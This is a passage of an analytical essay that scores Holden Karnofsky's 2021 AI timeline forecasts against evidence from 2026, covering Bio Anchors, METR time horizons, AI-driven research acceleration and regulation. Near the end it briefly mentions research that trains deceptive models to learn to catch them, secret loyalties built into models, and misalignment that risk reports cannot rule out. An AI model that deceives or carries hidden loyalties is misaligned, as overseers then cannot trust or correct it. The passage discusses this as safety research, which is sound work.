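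Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky, and he answered doubters more generally in another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had raised but still found the method useful. If even the computing power required by very high estimates becomes affordable this century, there is some reason to think transformative AI won't take much longer than that. This is a fair defence of "probably by 2100", even if AI arrives early, but a poor one of "about 50% by 2060", because that forecast is an attempt to pinpoint.

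In December 2025, Yudkowsky made a more serious charge, that Open Philanthropy had relied on *Bio Anchors* and Carlsmith's report on AI risk, which gave roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe, to decide who got money. He also argued that it had promoted the two reports at the expense of sounder views, and recalled staff telling him that they represented the foundation's thinking. He did not think that conceding a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was an excuse. He compared it to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship announcing that his expert analysis shows a 10% chance of trouble within a week. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had any real power over grants before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

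People who had worked at or with the foundation disputed this. One thought that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, partly because staff expected to have more influence in those scenarios. Another said that Davidson's next model, which gave earlier dates, had existed as a spreadsheet since December 2021, so ChatGPT had not prompted it. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had bet at even odds in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and said this might turn out to be the worse forecast.

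Yudkowsky is right about the published dates. He remembered the foundation's leaders as leaning, if anything, later than Cotra, and Karnofsky's 2060 is later than her 2055. The claim about money is harder to settle because both sides mostly offered recollections. A list of grants sorted by the timeline each was based on would be much better evidence.

### What went wrong in the model

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander offered a partial defence. He used John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's newer model, which kept Cotra's framework and added AI's own help with research. Alexander found that both forecasters had come close on spending and the price of computation but had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was around 200%. Over ten years, the first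 rate makes algorithms 14 times as efficient and the second about 59,000 times.

Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study which found that matching AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise something that nobody has built, but even 70% would have been far too low. Later work suggested that progress is instead fastest at the difficult frontier, where plenty of easy improvements remain.

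Alexander concluded that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Crox's own numbers are further apart, at about 12 and 2.5. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical compute alone, so he may have mixed up two figures. The choice matters quite a lot over twelve orders of magnitude:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, starting from 2020 |
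|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (expected, Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (expected, Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (actual, Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (actual, Crox) | 11 | 2031 |

These calculations are rough because neither forecaster assumed a constant rate, but they show that an error in the growth rate can shift the forecast date by decades.

Crox's calculation doesn't support Alexander's further claim that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the right growth figures, and that a single bad parameter had therefore spoiled an otherwise impressive forecast. Correcting the growth rates only moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the computation required by a factor of 5,000, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That change alone moved the date to 2032.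 The assumption about required computation, a quantity Yudkowsky had called unknowable, therefore mattered more than the growth rates. Crox's new figure for it was also a guess, which he admitted was hard to ground in data.

Other critics objected to Alexander's treatment of the stranger anchors. He had said that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving an answer close to the sensible middle one. One critic replied that nobody would trust an economist who reached a reasonable growth forecast by averaging the Second Coming with a visit from generous aliens. In this critic's view, the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, should have cast doubt on the method that produced the other anchors.

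The same critic argued that "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when used, were the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had predicted. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thought this shift too small to count as a new paradigm. A commenter added that the gains soon become expensive, because users pay for the extra computation each time they use the model.

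Another criticism is that the conclusion may have come before the analysis. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised *Bio Anchors* highly, recalled setting every parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he believed and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people don't just admit that the intuition comes first, if they can get either 2030 or 2050 out of the model. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Alexander doubted that social pressure had shaped Cotra's result, because she had used the only suitable study of algorithms. But she had other choices to make, and when she moved her date earlier in 2022, she listed about five reasons, none of which was simply that algorithms were improving faster.

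A model this flexible can still be useful for showing which beliefs lead to which dates, but it should have included much more uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made this criticism well before Alexander's piece. He argued that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single numbers for key quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Newer dates

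Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI moved from about 2050 in the original report to 2040 in 2022. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. A month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". She now works at METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete.

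Kokotajlo's group also shortened its timelines. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is a lower bar than PASTA, so the date isn't directly comparable with Karnofsky's, but it would be strange to expect programmers to become dispensable in 2028 and the automation of research to take another 32 years.

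None of this proves that the 2060 forecast was wrong. Alexander judged the corrected model a success because its date of 2030 matched what informed people expected in early 2026, and those people could be mistaken too.

### Scoring a forecast before its date

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast of transformative AI by 2036 scores 0.81 if it arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Karnofsky's "more than 10%" can't be scored exactly, because 11% and 90% both satisfy it.

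The absence of transformative AI so far barely counts for or against the forecast. If you spread a 10% chance evenly over the 15 years to 2036, a little over a third of it, or less than four percentage points, falls before the end of 2026. Someone who held that forecast should hardly have expected to see transformative AI by now.

Changes in a forecast are more informative. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she says 10% now, she should see at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%, because the event should happen in at least half of the cases where she does. So anyone who in 2021 gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and gives 50% today has made a change they should have thought at most 20% likely. One such change could be bad luck, but Cotra's dates kept moving in the same direction, which is harder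 to explain that way.

We can also check the parts of a forecast that already have answers, as Alexander and Crox did with spending and algorithms. But we can't check the part that mattered most in Crox's calculation, how much computation is enough for transformative AI, until someone builds it.

Even then, people may disagree about whether transformative AI has arrived, because Karnofsky's "qualitatively different future" leaves plenty of room for judgement. Cotra defined it more exactly, as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. An AI system that was not yet used that widely could therefore meet her definition while the growth statistics still looked ordinary.

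## What he said in 2021 against the world of 2026

Karnofsky also made claims in 2021 that don't depend on a date, mostly about what AI would learn first and what we would notice along the way. He hedged nearly all of them and offered a few only because Wiblin pressed him to pick something.

### One second, ten seconds, a hundred

Wiblin asked what AI would look like on its way to human level. It might match the abilities of ants first and apes later, develop as a child does, or learn to do whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know, but that he would choose the last of these if he had to guess. He said AI couldn't yet do everything a person can do in one second. In his essay on trends, he also doubted that anyone could draw a chart of AI's abilities with a vertical axis that experts wouldn't argue about.

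METR drew such a chart in March 2025, using nearly the scale he had guessed at. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. METR then sets AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve, which we can write as:

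P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

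The horizon then grew quickly. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and scored about 12 hours. In November METR published a new version of the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models can finish tasks that take an expert about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace each of Karnofsky's tenfold steps takes almost exactly a year. A 40-hour week is 144,000 seconds, so AI has climbed a little over five of those steps.

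The longest time-horizon estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Professionals had timed only five of the 31 long tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. The November version adds longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates too. A tenfold increase in time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

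A more serious doubt is whether the chart describes ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In November METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

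*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measures in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's METR figures are extrapolations from another index, so the exact ratios don't deserve much trust. But OpenAI's figures also suggest a shorter horizon. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which would put the length of task they complete half the time at hours rather than a week.

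Karnofsky's guess holds up rather well for software but poorly as he stated it, because he was talking about anything a person can do in a given time, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work. He was right that experts would argue over the axis.

### The polite order of jobs

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that nobody had grounds to count on AI taking the worst-paid jobs first, as many people then assumed. In the version he described, AI would replace truck drivers and assembly-line workers first, then teachers and IT support, then doctors and lawyers, and finally scientists. He said this would be "a really polite way for AI to develop", since it would follow our own opinion of whose work is valuable.

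He was right to doubt it. AI is now proving famous theorems and writing much of the code at AI companies, while people still drive most of the trucks. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer immediately. That favours programming and mathematics, which are among the better-paid kinds of desk work.

Within a profession, though, the old order may partly hold. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Employment among older workers in those occupations held steady or grew. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, could explain some of this, and the data end in 2025. The pattern fits METR's remark that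 its time horizons describe what a newcomer with little context can do, since junior employees are roughly in that position.

### Warning signs

Karnofsky didn't expect transformative AI to arrive overnight, though he couldn't rule it out. He told 80,000 Hours that people would probably notice "other crazy stuff" and see AI become more and more economically relevant before it could automate science. He compared 2021 to the early weeks of COVID-19, when anyone who looked at case numbers could see where things were heading but the schools were still open.

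AI revenue has become noticeable. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Todd noticed that much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI only 3- to 4-fold. He left open whether that could last. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had barely moved in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December.

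This forecast counts as correct, but it was easy to get right, because almost any path short of a sudden jump would have made it correct. We also can't know how much warning these signs give until we know what they are warning of.

He was also at least partly right about the missing field of experts. He thought one was coming but might not have time to form "before all the crazy stuff happens". METR and Epoch AI both began work after the interview and now produce much of the evidence that people argue about.

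### How much of research AI now does

PASTA doesn't exist yet, but parts of it do, most strikingly in mathematics. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers that had stood since 1859. The forum writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching hard enough, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade.

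Mathematics is one of the most favourable cases, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. Research on AI itself matters more to Karnofsky's argument, because his feedback loop would start there.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments, a skill researchers call taste. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that models can't design a useful evaluation, probably because the TasteVal tasks, though open-ended, end in a measurable result, while deciding which evaluation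 is worth having does not.

The most important evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI doing the research. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion about causes.

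Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply for the researchers. (She took no part in her employer's assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.) Effective compute also depends on hardware, so if AI speeds up only the software, software must improve at more than twice its old rate to double the total rate of progress. If half of the progress used to come from software, then speeding up the total by a factor of *s* requires speeding up software progress by a factor of 2*s* − 1.

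Better software in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, in which the two matter equally and progress depends on the square root of each. With the computing power fixed, labour must then rise by the *square* of the speed-up in software:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed |
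|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The middle row is close to Cotra's estimate of 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because the easy ideas now run out faster. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. The other two rows apply the same formula to METR's range, and their results go from the equivalent of a useful assistant to something like an army.

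Cotra's figure is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally, but the agreement deserves less weight than it seems to. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, thought the report's staff survey was little evidence about overall risk, partly because people answer such questions poorly. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research *before* automating all of it.

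That objection bears on what Karnofsky called the weakest point in his series, the need for full automation. If AI has doubled the pace while people still do part of the work, then a large speed-up doesn't require full automation, though it may still stall at the last tasks that need people. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that doesn't rule out one that nobody has reached yet.

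OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also announced there that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models, so they still need supervision. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

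### Ordinary growth

None of this is visible in world economic growth. The International Monetary Fund put growth at a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, about a tenth of the 30% that would count as explosive. American labour productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3% a year over the same period, a respectable rate well within its historical range.

One reading is that we are still early. OpenAI's $50 billion is about 0.04% of a world economy of more than $110 trillion. Even if it grew 4.7-fold every year, as the leading companies did in 2025, it would take two years to reach 1%. Todd pointed out that revenue also understates what AI is worth to its users, because competition from free models holds prices down. On this view, AI could be transforming research for some time before the statistics moved much, and Karnofsky never claimed that ordinary growth would rise gradually first.

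On the other reading, the weak links that Jones and other economists described are already holding AI back. AI improves quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, and the remaining work limits overall progress. Epoch's office tasks fit this reading, as does Naam's claim that the gap between forecasts and OpenAI's internal horizon widened between June and October.

Growth figures can't yet distinguish the two, since both predict about 3% for now. The judgement tasks are a better test. If models improve at them as fast as they did at coding, but a few years later, that would favour a lag. If models stay poor at them while coding horizons reach months, the economists will look right. METR hasn't tested these tasks for long enough to show a trend.

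### Brain emulation

Karnofsky didn't expect digital people this century without PASTA. He told 80,000 Hours that neuroscience was moving "a lot more slowly than AI". That still looks correct. In 2024 a collaboration published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

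A wiring diagram is also much less than an emulation. It shows which cells connect, but omits much of the information about how strongly they affect one another and how those effects change as the animal learns. Researchers have used the fly's diagram to build simplified simulations that predict some of its responses, which is encouraging but very far from simulating a person. The gap doesn't count against Karnofsky, because the condition he set hasn't been met. He also said that if someone had shown him digital people were impossible, he would have put the chance of an equally strange future at about 50/50.

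### What anyone can do about it

In 2021 Karnofsky was most troubled by the question of what to do about his forecasts. Open Philanthropy was funding a lot of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend. He supported that research, but told Wiblin he couldn't claim that any of it was "making us noticeably safer". Much of it was theoretical or used systems that weren't very smart, and he could say only that his favourite work might help.

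When Karnofsky returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, he listed 39 projects he wanted people to take up. They ranged from deliberately training deceptive models to learn how to catch them, to stopping anyone from building secret loyalties into a model. He now thought there was plenty of concrete work with clear goals. By then he also worked for Anthropic, which hires people to do this work and is also competing to build the AI systems that make it necessary. In 2021 he had worried that racing to build AI could be "exactly how we let this whole thing spin out of control".

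Having more projects to work on doesn't necessarily make AI safer. METR (2026), in its October review of Anthropic's risk report, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". By that account, Karnofsky's uncomfortable answer from 2021 has changed less than the list of projects suggests.

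In 2021 Karnofsky also suggested that perhaps nobody should be allowed to build really huge models, or that doing so should at least carry a stigma, until they could give certain assurances about safety and had a plan for who would govern the result. He said the idea needed a lot more work. Companies have since written part of it into their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Karnofsky later worked on, sets thresholds that call for stronger precautions. One is "dramatically accelerated progress", meaning that capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic already had.

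That disagreement shows the weakness of an arrangement in which the company writes the threshold, holds most of the evidence, and decides when it has crossed. Mowshowitz goes further and would consider stopping the labs, because he expects an early takeoff to kill everyone.

Governments have begun to do some of the judging. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. In the United States, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compared three proposals before Congress, none of them law. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That is later than Karnofsky had in mind, because a company can use a model internally long before selling it. The draft SAFE AI Act is closer to what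 he had in mind. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
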